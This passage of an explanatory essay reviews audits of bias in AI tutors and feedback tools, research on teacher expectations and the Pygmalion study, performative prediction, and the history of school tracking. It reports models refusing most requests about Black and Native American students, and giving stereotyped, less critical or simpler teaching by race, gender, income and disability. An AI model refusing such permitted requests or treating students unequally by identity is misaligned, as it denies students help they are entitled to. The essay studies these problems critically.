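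Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. This could hold them back, since a student is unlikely to fix a weak argument that nobody has pointed out. Human teachers also do this, sometimes because they worry about seeming racist. The Hechinger Report notes that the differences would be hard to notice in any one piece of feedback, so a teacher who checks a few replies would probably miss them.

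The researchers chose each set of words because it was more common in the feedback for that description, then counted the words in the same feedback. The shares in the table were therefore bound to rise, so only the sizes of the increases are informative. The word lists for identity also depended heavily on the essay topic. Only 24 to 38 percent of the top words for race and gender were the same for both topics, compared with 63 to 72 percent for achievement, learning needs and motivation. Many of the words that differed were near-synonyms, but the figures still suggest that the models respond more consistently to "unmotivated" than to "Asian".

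Calling the student White also raised the share of the "Black" words from 1.0 to 1.4 percent, so some of the effect comes from mentioning race at all.

Tan and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. The students' real backgrounds, which the models could only have guessed from the writing, had even less effect, often about a tenth that of a stated description.

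### Whole tutoring conversations

*EduFair-Bench* (September 2026) extends the paired audit to conversations. In it, five AI tutors taught a simulated student, using 1,907 questions from math, physics and chemistry. The tutors were a small Llama model, a small Qwen model, a version of that Qwen model with extra training in teaching (TutorRL), a larger DeepSeek reasoning model and GPT-5-mini, which got only 30 percent of the questions to save money.

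The tutor's prompt described the student in one of nine ways: as female or male, as native-born or an immigrant, as having English or another first language, or as coming from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The same small language model always played the student, with instructions to struggle, lose interest and ask for the answer. Those instructions did not mention the student's background, so any consistent difference between the nine versions came from the tutor.

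Another model then judged each of the tutor's turns. It checked whether the tutor recognized the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student something to work out, and corrected them gently. On a sample of 180 turns, its judgments agreed well with those of three human annotators.

The measure of unequal treatment, |*r*|, takes some explaining. Suppose the tutor answers five questions once for a native English speaker and once for a student with another first language, and the judge scores how often it recognized mistakes. The differences between the two scores are 0.05, 0.10, −0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, where a positive number favors the English speaker. The researchers rank these by size, ignoring the sign, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. The positive differences have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 12, and the negative one has rank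 3. Then

*r* = (12 − 3) / (12 + 3) = 0.6

If all five differences favored the English speaker, *r* would be 1, even if each was tiny. So *r* mostly measures how consistently one group comes out ahead, and a value of 0.6 does not mean the gap is large or that it is 0.6 standard deviations.

The researchers then average the absolute value, |*r*|, over several teaching behaviors so that opposite gaps don't cancel out. A tutor that recognizes more mistakes for one group and gives more step-by-step guidance to the other treats them differently, even though neither group is clearly better off. But taking absolute values also turns random variation into a positive number, so a tutor that treats everyone alike could easily have an average |*r*| of 0.05. The researchers treat 0.10 as the smallest gap that matters.

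The largest gaps came from language and immigration cues in physics. They were 0.28 for language and 0.22 for immigration with the DeepSeek tutor, and 0.21 for language with GPT-5-mini. Averaged over all five tutors and three subjects, though, only language stands out, with a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.10 for both immigration and family income and 0.08 for gender.

The individual results are noisy. The study gives a 95 percent confidence interval for *r* for each tutor, subject and teaching behavior. For gender, income and first language, the interval excluded zero in 43 of 225 comparisons. If the tutors had treated everyone alike, about 11 would have done so by chance. Nearly half of the 43 concern first language, which supports the conclusion that tutors respond most to that cue.

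Training a tutor to teach better narrowed some gaps and widened others. TutorRL is the Qwen tutor after reinforcement learning that rewarded good teaching. In physics, this training reduced the gap in how gently the tutor corrected students from 0.29 to 0.16, but increased the gap in recognizing mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21. The language gap grew in all three subjects, including from 0.07 to 0.14 in math, while the gender and income gaps in chemistry shrank to almost nothing. The average gap barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.10. A company therefore can't assume that a tutor that teaches better is also fairer. The Llama tutor, one of the weakest models, had the smallest gaps overall.

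Names had a larger effect here than in the essay audit. The prompts used the names Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon. For GPT-5-mini, the gaps between names averaged 0.11, the same as for stated descriptions. For Llama, the physics gap between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity reached 0.21. But each combination of gender and ethnicity had only one name, and a model may associate "Michael" with many things besides being a Western man. A fair test would need dozens of names per group.

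The researchers also tested tutors that had the wrong idea of a student's gender, by telling the simulated student one gender and the tutor another. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps in teaching were larger than when the two matched. This suggests that a wrong guess about a student can affect teaching, although few real students state their gender while working on a physics problem.

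None of these results shows a loss of learning. The simulated student never took a test, and the study doesn't estimate how many test points a given |*r*| corresponds to.

### Who gets the easier explanation

Other audits have looked at how difficult a tutor makes its explanations. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with 27 descriptions of students and more than 17,000 explanations. In one task, the model chose among several ready-made explanations for, say, a "low-income student". In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the study used word and sentence length to estimate the school grade needed to read it.

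Income and disability made the most difference, while gender and race made the least. GPT-4o gave disabled students harder texts than other students when it chose from existing ones, but easier texts when it wrote its own. Weissburg and colleagues count both as bias, since a text that is too hard can also hinder learning. GPT-4o explained exchange rates using apples and oranges for a low-income student and international business for a high-income one. The models often answered "Hispanic" students in Spanish, although the prompt was in English.

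The prompts instructed the model to fit the explanation to the student's experience and prior knowledge but gave it only one fact, such as the student's income. A model can hardly follow that instruction without stereotyping. It could instead answer everyone alike or object, and some models did object before choosing an explanation anyway. Llama refused more than 90 percent of requests about Black and Native American students and under 20 percent of the others. Such refusals would leave some students without an explanation.

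Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, wrote 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American students and gave them to four models with math and science problems. Each profile combined income, disability, gender, college and either caste or race. Income affected every model's responses in both countries, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81. Caste and race by themselves mostly had no significant effect.

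The gaps were larger when disadvantages combined, reaching 2.55 grade levels between two kinds of student profile. Changing a single trait usually made much less difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade level 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones, a difference few readers would notice. Individual answers sometimes differed far more. Asked about an electrical circuit, one model gave a wealthy student at an elite college a solution at grade level 18.7 and a disabled, low-income student from a rural area one at 8.4. The second solution spent so long on basic definitions that it hit the length limit before finishing the problem.

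Even among students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, models wrote explanations about 2.6 grade levels simpler for those schooled in Hindi or a regional language than for those schooled in English. All of these students had passed the same very competitive national entrance exam, so the models had good evidence that the students could follow the physics. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simpler English may help some students, but the models inferred a need for it from a student's background, without any sample of the student's English.

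Reading level is also an imperfect measure of an explanation's quality. A clear explanation of a circuit in short words can teach more than a dense one, perhaps even to an advanced student. The circuit example is troubling mainly because the explanation left out the later steps.

### Concrete data reduces the gaps

Most of these prompts gave the model little except the student's identity. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) tested whether better information about the student changes the results. It asked six models to act as school counselors and answer questions about invented students, such as which courses or colleges would suit them. Each answer was a single choice on a scale of 1 to 4. The study collected 243,000 replies to prompts that varied the student's race and gender, social class or immigrant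 background, or gave no such information.

The prompts also varied in how much information they gave the model about the student. Some referred only to "a student" or "a low-income student" who needed advice. Others described the student as hardworking or sometimes disengaged. The most detailed included a grade point average, an attendance rate and a disciplinary record.

A student's group shifted the answer by 0.19 points on average with vague descriptions and by 0.07 with concrete data. For social class, the average shift fell from 0.31 when the model had no other information to 0.08 when it had average grades and attendance. For race, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. With no other information, the counselor rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of students with no stated background, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher.

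A likely explanation is that a model told only that a student is "low-income" has nothing else about the student to base its answer on. Adding a grade point average of 2.8 gives the model more relevant information, so its answer depends less on the label.

This is the best evidence in these audits for adapting to demonstrated skill, though it comes from counseling, not tutoring. A record of a student's recent answers on equivalent fractions is more specific than a grade average, so it might reduce the gaps further, but none of these studies tested that. The results also suggest that a tutor is most likely to stereotype a student in the first few minutes, before the student has answered anything, so a few quick questions at the start would help.

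Concrete data didn't always close these gaps, however. One of the six models, DeepSeek Reasoner, still favored students with a stated background by 0.29 points when it had their grades. When the models judged whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside causes, the data reversed the gap. They blamed immigrant students 0.25 points more than others when given vague praise, but 0.30 points less when given average grades and attendance. Information about the Indian students' elite college didn't remove the gaps in the explanations either. Adding good data makes stereotyping less likely, but leaving out an irrelevant label prevents the label from causing it.

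After correcting for the number of tests, Adamczyk and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 111 of 756 combinations of question, group and level of detail, or about 15 percent.

### Audits that found little

Some audits have found no clear difference. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, a report from the tutoring nonprofit UPchieve, compared models' scores with standardized test results and found no statistically significant racial bias. UPchieve still suspected that models could pass such tests but treat students unequally in practice, partly because the models were unreliable and tended to agree with users.

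*Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of…* compared students' math answers containing dialect features with copies converted to standard English. Small changes in the number of dialect features didn't affect GPT's scores, but changes to the instructions did. One reason may be that a math score leaves less room for stereotypes than a page of feedback. The result doesn't contradict the finding that models give simpler explanations to questions in African American English, since a model can score an answer correctly and still give condescending feedback.

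Outside education, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes Vohra and Ravikiran's study of hiring, lending and medical triage. They published their plan in advance and changed only the names in the applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. Whether they asked the model to rate or rank the applications mattered about as much as the names did, so a different way of asking could also change the gap found in any audit described here.

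Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested an actual product, Carnegie Learning's math tutor LiveHint AI, in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*. They sent it messages from simulated students with small changes, such as adding "I am Spanish", switching from American to Indian English, or inserting typos and slang. *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), a guest post for Digital Promise by the company's director of AI engineering, reports that the results depended on the underlying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than others to switch to Spanish when a student mentioned being Spanish, and to explain more and use simpler words when the message had typos or slang. The post doesn't report how large these differences were overall, so it is better evidence that the choice of model matters than that the tutor was fair.

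### From the audits to real tutors

Most of the students in these audits were simulated or invented, and the students who wrote the real essays in *Marked Pedagogies* never saw the feedback. *EduFair-Bench* points out that it would be unethical to give real children worse teaching in order to measure it. Using a fixed student also makes the comparison clean. But real students can ask for a harder problem or complain that a hint was obvious, which may correct a tutor's first impression. They may also lose confidence, which simulated students can't do. So the real effects could be smaller or larger than the audits suggest.

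The audits also lag behind the technology. Several tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Education Week (2026) notes that Tan and colleagues didn't test the newest models, but that the ones they tested commonly underlie school products such as MagicSchool and School AI. A school may therefore use an old model long after better ones appear.

The newest results are mixed. In the counseling study, GPT-5.2 was the least biased model, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 groups, while Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest gaps between rich and poor students. GPT-5-mini, from the same company as GPT-5.2, had some of the widest gaps in *EduFair-Bench*. The two studies used different measures, and a one-letter answer reveals much less than a conversation. Still, unequal treatment evidently varies between language models, and a newer version isn't automatically better. *Implicit Grading Bias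 in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on selecting students which found that the size and direction of bias can change between versions of a model, so a company would have to repeat its audit after every update. None of these audits of teaching and counseling covers the strongest models of late 2026.

Critics can also object that real AI tutors don't get prompts like "The student is Black". When a teacher writes such a sentence, a model may reasonably respond as if the teacher wants the student's identity to matter, so the audits may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. The weak effects of names in *Marked Pedagogies* support this objection.

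Tan and colleagues point out that schools increasingly connect feedback tools to systems that hold students' records, including demographic data and disability status. A teacher may also paste in a class profile, and a student may mention moving to the country last year. Without any of this, the model can still guess a student's identity. But tests that state the identity don't exactly predict how a model will respond when it guesses. The pain-management audit describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. An auditor therefore has to test the cues that a particular product will actually receive, such as names for a tutor that greets students by name and dialect for one that reads their messages.

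### When a difference is good teaching

Tan and colleagues write that adapting to a student's identity or needs may be better than ignoring them, as long as the developer makes the approach explicit and takes responsibility for it. Someone learning English may need an explanation of verb tenses that a native speaker doesn't, and a student with dyslexia may prefer shorter sentences. An audit that counts every difference in how a tutor treats students as bias would also count this help as bias.

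In the essay audit, when the prompt described a student as an English learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and apostrophes and less about claims, evidence and reasoning, even though the essay was the same. The student needed both kinds of feedback, but the language support partly replaced the comments on the argument. A tutor could avoid this by first writing the feedback it would give anyone and then adding notes on language.

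It also matters whether the student has stated a need or the tutor has guessed it. A student who says they are learning English gives the tutor a reason to define "what remained" in a word problem, but an ethnic label doesn't, since many Hispanic students in the United States speak only English. In the essay audit, the models gave some of the same language corrections in both cases. With only an ethnic label, a tutor has to guess the student's language from their ethnicity, then guess from the language which errors deserve attention.

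It is hard to find a teaching reason for the differences by race and gender. Nobody has shown that girls revise better after a comment beginning "I love", or that Black students learn more from praise for their stories than from criticism of their evidence. Weissburg and colleagues note that having a teacher students can relate to is associated with better results, especially for students from marginalized groups. That could be a reason to adapt feedback to identity, but a chatbot that writes "girls like us", as GPT-3.5 did in one comment, has no shared experience to offer.

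As with learning styles, a difference in teaching is worth keeping only if it helps students learn more. The audits didn't measure learning, so they don't show which differences are harmful, except where a student plainly lost something, such as the end of a physics solution. Language is often simpler to handle, because tutors can let students choose it, as Digital Promise's guest post suggests. A student who mentions being Spanish can then stay in English, and one who wants Spanish can ask for it.

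## How a belief about a student can make itself true

The audits measured how a description of a student changes a tutor's replies, not what happens to the student afterward. The student may come to fit the description. If a tutor predicts that Sam will struggle with fractions and therefore teaches him less, Sam will know less, and the prediction will look right.

A *self-fulfilling inference* is a belief about a student that changes their teaching so that the belief becomes true. Suppose a tutor predicts on Monday that Sam will fail Friday's fractions test. The prediction is self-fulfilling if Sam would have passed with harder lessons but failed because the prediction led the tutor to give him easier ones. If he would have failed even with the best teaching the tutor could give, the prediction was accurate but did not cause the failure. If he solves three hard problems on Wednesday and the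 tutor drops the prediction, it was a mistake that later evidence corrected.

If Sam is predicted to fail and then fails, the record alone doesn't show whether the prediction helped cause the failure. Finding out requires knowing how Sam would have done with different teaching, which usually takes an experiment.

A belief can also seem to come true without affecting the student. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, calls this bias. A teacher who overrates a student may give their essay a higher grade than a teacher who underrates them would.

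### The Pygmalion experiment

The most famous study of such beliefs is *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson. In 1965 they gave an IQ test to the children at "Oak School", their name for a public elementary school in a poor community. They told the teachers it was a new test that could identify children about to make an intellectual spurt, and they named about a fifth of the children, whom they had actually picked at random. After a school year, they compared the IQ gains of the named children with those of the rest.

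| Grade | Named children | Average gain, named children | Average gain, other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 |

The named children gained 3.8 points more on average, but almost all of this difference came from the 19 in the first two grades. Jussim lists five named children with bizarre scores, including one who went from 17 to 110 and another from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference disappears. A child who scores 17 on a written test probably didn't try, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that very young children's scores depend heavily on how willing they are to attempt the questions.

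Critics found other problems. The teachers gave the final test themselves, so they could have coached the children they expected to do well. FORRT's *Pygmalion Effect* recounts Richard Snow's objections that a fifth of the children never took the second test and that the teachers reportedly couldn't remember which children the researchers had named. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in the Midwest, he found no gain in overall IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the named girls gained more than the other girls at Oak School but less than the other girls in the Midwest.

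The experiment also didn't test the case that matters most for Sam, in which a teacher wrongly expects little of a child, because it only raised teachers' expectations.

### How large the effect usually is

Only about a third of the early attempts to replicate the effect succeeded, according to Jussim. Critics saw this as a failure, while supporters pointed out that chance alone would produce about one success in 20. A 1978 review of 345 studies, many of them outside schools, established that expectations can make themselves true. For IQ, *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) pooled 18 experiments and found an average effect size of only 0.11.

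Deceiving teachers is artificial, so other researchers record what teachers expect at the start of the year and compare it with test results at the end, adjusting for students' earlier achievement and background. Jussim reports that students typically score 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation in their teacher's expectations. A student whose teacher's expectations are one standard deviation above average would therefore finish about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations ahead of an otherwise similar student whose teacher's expectations are one standard deviation below.

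Even this may be too high. A later book chapter by Jussim, also called *Teacher Expectations*, finds an average of 0.17 when every study counts equally, but 0.07 when larger studies count for more. Small studies with weak results are less likely to be published, which would inflate the simple average.

Teachers are also mostly right about their students. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement, and self-fulfilling effects for the rest. *Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance relate to socioeconomic and genetic factors* (2022), which followed children in England, found that teachers' expectations accounted for 78 percent of the variation in national exam results at age 11 and 85 percent at age 14. Those figures include any effect the expectations had on the students,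 so they overstate accuracy somewhat.

Jussim and Harber's *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), a review of 35 years of research, concludes that the effects are real but typically small, and may be more likely to fade than to build up over time. The exception is students from stigmatized groups, for whom the effects may be powerful. Jussim's examples are African American students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. The audited tutors sometimes simplified their explanations or held back criticism for students in these same groups.

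Other researchers think the effects are large. Rubie-Davies and Hattie, in *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (2025), cite an average effect size of 0.58 across nine meta-analyses. They argue that averages over all teachers hide the ones who do the most harm or good. They find a difference of 0.87 between classes taught by teachers who expect large gains from everyone and classes taught by teachers who expect small gains.

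Two things probably inflate these figures. Learning and the Brain's *The Pygmalion Effect* reports that in one review, 40 percent of the studies of academic results ignored what students already knew at the start. In such studies, a teacher who correctly expects a strong student to do well seems to have caused the result. The teachers with high expectations in Rubie-Davies's research also explained ideas more carefully, asked everyone harder questions and managed their classes better, so their students may have learned more because of the teaching rather than the expectations.

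The low-expectation teachers in that research thought that low achievers needed repetitive practice of basic skills, while the other teachers gave challenging work to everyone. This difference is more relevant to software than the size of the gap, because a tutor that picks tasks by predicted ability could easily give repetitive practice to the students it predicts will do poorly.

Other studies have examined how teachers' expectations affect students. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, followed 1,026 German first graders and found that teachers' inaccurate expectations predicted achievement at the end of the year, but that differences in teachers' feedback explained little of this. In a 2025 experiment, *Correlations and comparisons of teacher expectations achievement motivation academic achievement and creativity*, researchers did what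 Rosenthal and Jacobson had not and told some junior high teachers for a semester that their students had low potential and others that theirs had high potential. The students' motivation accounted for about 45 percent of the effect on achievement. With only those two groups, the experiment can't show whether the high expectations helped or the low ones hurt.

### What a style label adds

Labels are an especially strong source of expectations. Jussim notes that teachers rely heavily on diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled", presumably because they sound scientific, and that schools often apply them to the wrong students. A learning style label also sounds scientific, and people don't treat it as neutral.

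In *Beware the myth*, Sun, Norton and Nancekivell (2023) told 73 American children aged 6 to 12 about two students, one who learned best by using their eyes and one who learned best by using their hands. On a scale from 1 (not smart) to 4 (really smart), the children rated the visual learner 2.88 and the hands-on learner 2.26, an effect size of 0.58. Parents rated them 3.02 and 2.55, and thought the hands-on learner was sportier.

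In another experiment, 200 parents and teachers predicted the two students' report card grades. They expected the visual learner to get about a B-plus in math and the hands-on learner just under a B, a gap of 1.07 standard deviations. They predicted similar gaps in language arts and social studies, no gap in science, and better grades for the hands-on learner in gym, music and art.

The participants knew nothing else about these invented students, and a real teacher who has seen a child's math work would presumably rely less on the label. The study also measured only beliefs, so it is evidence that a label changes expectations, but not that those expectations change what a student learns. Still, it makes it less plausible that style labels are harmless. Fallace, the historian of learning styles, told Publishers Weekly, in *Why Learning Styles Need to Go Away* (2025), that "kinesthetic" is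 the most dangerous of the labels because educators had long attached it to nonwhite students. If a tutor's memory describes Sam as a hands-on learner, a teacher who reads the note may expect less of him in math, and a language model trained on people's writing might have the same bias.

### The loop in a tutor

A tutor can make its belief about a student come true through the tasks it chooses, even if it is never cold or discouraging. Suppose Lena and Sam can both solve 40 percent of hard fraction problems and nearly all the easy ones. Each hard problem they practice with feedback raises their chance of solving the next hard one by 3 percentage points. Easy problems teach them nothing new. The tutor has a note that Sam is not good with numbers, so it predicts that he will fall behind Lena and gives her ten hard problems and him ten easy ones.

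| | Hard problems solved at the start | Practice | Hard problems solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 40% | 10 hard | 70% |
| Sam | 40% | 10 easy | 40% |

When the tutor tests them both, Sam really is 30 points behind. The prediction was false on the first day, but the data now support it. If the company trains its next model on these records, that model will learn that students with notes like Sam's do badly on hard problems. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a model's predictions change the world and therefore the data used to retrain the model.

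Until the final test, nothing Sam did could have corrected the tutor's estimate of him. Suppose the tutor gives a 20 percent probability that Sam can solve 40 percent of hard problems, and an 80 percent probability that he can solve only 10 percent. Either kind of student would get 90 percent of the easy problems right. Ten right answers on easy problems are therefore equally likely in both cases, and the tutor's probability that Sam is the stronger student stays at 20 percent. This is a case of *selective labels*, a gap in the data that arises because the tutor has results only for the problems it chose to give him.

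The stronger kind of student is four times as likely as the weaker kind to solve a hard problem, so one right answer raises the probability that Sam is the stronger kind from 20 to 50 percent. A second right answer raises it to 80 percent. A wrong first answer would lower it only from 20 to 14 percent, because even the stronger kind usually gets hard problems wrong.

An occasional hard problem would therefore give Sam practice and give the tutor evidence of what he can do. If two of every ten problems are hard, his chance of solving a hard problem reaches 46 percent after the first ten instead of staying at 40, and he has a 66 percent chance of solving at least one of the two. After 30 problems, six of them hard, the chance that he has solved at least one is 98 percent. Sam would still progress much more slowly than Lena, so the tutor has to give him more hard problems as soon as he starts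 to solve them.

The schedule for these test problems shouldn't depend on the tutor's estimate of the student. If it did, the students with the lowest estimates would get the fewest test problems, even though their estimates most need checking. If the note about Sam was right, he loses a few minutes on problems he can't do yet, and the tutor can tell him they are a stretch and help him through them.

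The example assumes that every hard problem teaches the same amount, but beginners usually learn more with a lot of support, so a student who could solve only 10 percent of hard problems might gain little from ten of them. Giving easier work to a student who needs it is good teaching, and the harm comes from giving it to Sam because of a note without ever checking whether Sam needs it.

Changing what an AI tutor does is easier than changing what a teacher does, because a developer can write a rule such as "two hard problems in every ten" into the software. *The effects of teacher expectation interventions on teachers' expectations and student achievement* reviews 19 attempts to raise teachers' expectations or limit the damage from low ones. Some targeted teachers' behavior, and others their awareness or beliefs.

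### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

Machine learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if making it changes what happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this can make a prediction come true or make it wrong. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a traffic forecast can defeat itself because drivers who hear about a jam take another road. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such effects made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can match the outcome it causes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an efficient procedure can always find such forecasts.

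But a forecast that matches the outcome it causes isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose the tutor gives hard problems to students it predicts will finish above 50 percent, and easy ones to everyone else. If it predicts 70 percent for Sam, he gets the hard problems and reaches 70. If it predicts 40 percent, he gets the easy ones and stays at 40, so either prediction would be exactly right.

Perdomo calls a way of predicting *performatively stable* if no alternative better fits the data that results from using it. Predicting 40 percent for Sam is stable because anyone who checks it against his record will find no error. A way of predicting is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would be more accurate on the data that would result from using that alternative. This test is stricter because it considers the different record Sam would have had if the tutor had predicted 70 percent. Perdomo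 proves that a stable set of predictions can be the worst available, even when judged only on accuracy. It can match the average outcome for every group and still explain none of the differences between people.

Accuracy is a poor goal for a tutor anyway. A standard measure of error takes the gap between the predicted chance and the result, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and squares it. If a tutor correctly predicts a chance of *p*, its average error is

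*p*(1 − *p*)

Even when a tutor knows a student's exact chance of success, its prediction has an expected squared error of 0.24 for a student at 40 percent, 0.21 for one at 70 percent and 0.09 for one at 10 percent. A tutor that only minimized this error would do better with Sam at 10 percent than at 70, because a student who nearly always fails is easy to predict. Perdomo points out that developers can instead choose a goal that rewards good outcomes.

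Medicine has the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. The patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner than before, which makes the model even better at separating short from long survival.

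Hard problems could work like the radiotherapy. Suppose a company has many students like Lena and Sam, and used to give each of them ten hard problems. All of them reached 70 percent, so a prediction that ranked students like Lena above students like Sam was no better than random guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. Once the tutor gives easy problems to the students like Sam, the AUC rises to 0.65. A company that tracked only the AUC would conclude that its tutor had improved.

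A prediction can also make itself false. If a tutor warns that Sam is likely to fail, gives him extra help and he passes, the warning will count as an error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose predicted chances match the real ones both before and after people start acting on them has changed nothing, so it is useless for making decisions. They therefore argue that developers should judge a prediction by whether using it improves outcomes.

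### Whether a tutor corrects itself

A tutor that updates its estimate after every answer should correct a wrong estimate much sooner than a teacher with 30 students. In the knowledge-tracing example, three right answers raised Lena's estimate from 0.10 to 0.96. Jussim found that self-fulfilling effects are stronger among teachers who don't revise their expectations when they get new information, whereas this kind of software revises its estimate after each answer.

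Raudenbush's results partly support this reply. When researchers gave teachers false information about pupils they hadn't yet met, the average effect size was 0.32. It was 0.26 after a week of prior contact, 0.08 after two weeks and −0.04 after more than two. Teachers who already knew their pupils apparently trusted what they had seen. But the other teachers also got to know their pupils during the experiments, and the false information still had an effect. Raudenbush suggests it may have influenced how they interpreted the children's behavior in the first days or weeks. Researchers also tended to deceive teachers more thoroughly in the experiments with little prior contact, which may explain part of the difference. A tutor that loads a profile before the student has answered anything is in the same position as the teachers who hadn't met their pupils.

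Whether a tutor corrects a wrong profile depends on how it uses the profile. If it has every student practice a skill until they master it, a low estimate leads to more problems of the same kind, and a student who can solve them soon proves the estimate wrong. If a low estimate leads to easier problems instead, the tutor may never get evidence that the student can solve harder ones. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, because a student who gets problems that are too hard will fail them, and the tutor will detect the error.

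The answers must also be able to change whatever determines how the tutor teaches. If the tutor's estimate for Sam on fractions rises to 0.96 but the note about numbers stays in its memory, a language model may keep simplifying its explanations. Someone has to delete the note or keep it out of the part of the system that teaches fractions.

The belief can also bias marking. A program can check whether 5/6 is right without knowing anything about Sam. But a language model that has seen the note may treat his reply "so I make them both sixths?" as a lucky guess, when it would treat the same words from Lena as understanding. Jussim describes this bias in teachers' grades, and here it would corrupt the evidence that was supposed to correct the belief. The simplest protection is to mark answers without access to the profile.

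Even if the tutor quickly corrects its estimate of a student, the correction may come too late to protect the student's motivation. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* notes that students may adjust their own expectations to match what they think a teacher expects. After a week of easy problems, Sam might decide that he is no good at fractions, and he might still believe it after the tutor corrects its estimate.

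All these experiments involved human teachers, so the evidence about AI tutors is indirect. Even EduFair-Bench, which gave some tutors false information about a student's gender, did not measure learning. A company could adapt the Pygmalion design without harming anyone by randomly raising the starting estimates of some new students and leaving the rest unchanged. If the students with raised estimates solved more hard problems than the others a month later, the unaltered estimates must have been holding some students back.

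The small average effects of teachers' expectations may not carry over to AI tutors. Schoolchildren usually get a new teacher every year, who may see them differently, which could be one reason the effects tend not to build up. An AI tutor can keep the same profile of a student across years and subjects, so a mistake in it could last much longer than one teacher's opinion.

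## School tracking, and whether adaptive software repeats it

*Tracking* means placing students in separate classes or courses by measured or presumed ability, often for years. An AI tutor that gave Sam easier work in every subject would do much the same thing without a separate classroom, so the evidence on tracking is relevant to it.

Several other practices sort students less rigidly. Setting, the usual form in English secondary schools, groups students by attainment in one subject, so Lena could be in a low set for math and a high one for history. Streaming groups students by general ability for every subject and is closer to American tracking. In within-class grouping, one teacher gives different work to different students in the same room. Acceleration lets a student take material earlier than usual, for example by skipping a grade or starting algebra a year early.

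*The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that some schools in one of the team's earlier trials confused setting with streaming. The difference matters because a student in a low track may lose access to whole courses, while a student in a low set in England is still entitled to the full math curriculum. The statistician John Jerrim wrote in 2019 that almost every English secondary school used setting or streaming for math (quoted in Tes, a British magazine for teachers).

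### From intelligence tests to the courts

In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal district court traced the sorting of children in California back to the first intelligence tests. Alfred Binet designed his test in Paris in 1905 to find children who needed help, and he objected to treating a score as a fixed quantity. Lewis Terman of Stanford, who published an American version in 1916, treated scores as fixed. He wrote that children who scored between about 70 and 80 could not master abstractions and belonged in special classes with practical lessons, and he thought such children were especially common in Mexican and Black families. California gave these classes a legal basis in 1921, and by 1927 more than 5,300 children were in special classes or schools.

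Terman used low scores to decide what children could never learn, although Binet had wanted to use them to decide what help a child needed next.

Washington, D.C., created the track system that led to the first federal ruling on tests and tracking. After the city ended legal segregation in 1954, tests showed that tenth graders' reading and arithmetic ranged from a second-grade level to above a twelfth-grade level. In 1956 the school system divided its high school students into four tracks: honors, a college-preparatory track, a general track for students who would go straight to work, and a basic track for those it considered slow learners. In 1959 it added a three-track version for younger children. The superintendent, Carl Hansen, assumed that schools could accurately measure each child's maximum ability and would move children up as they improved.

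The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967), examined how the system worked in practice. These were the 1964 enrollments at the high schools in the city's poorest and richest school neighborhoods:

| | Dunbar | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Median neighborhood income | under $4,000 | $10,374 |
| Black students | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| Basic track | 16.7% | no such track |
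| General track | 68.1% | 7.8% |
| College-preparatory track | 15.2% | 75.1% |
| Honors track | no such track | 17.1% |

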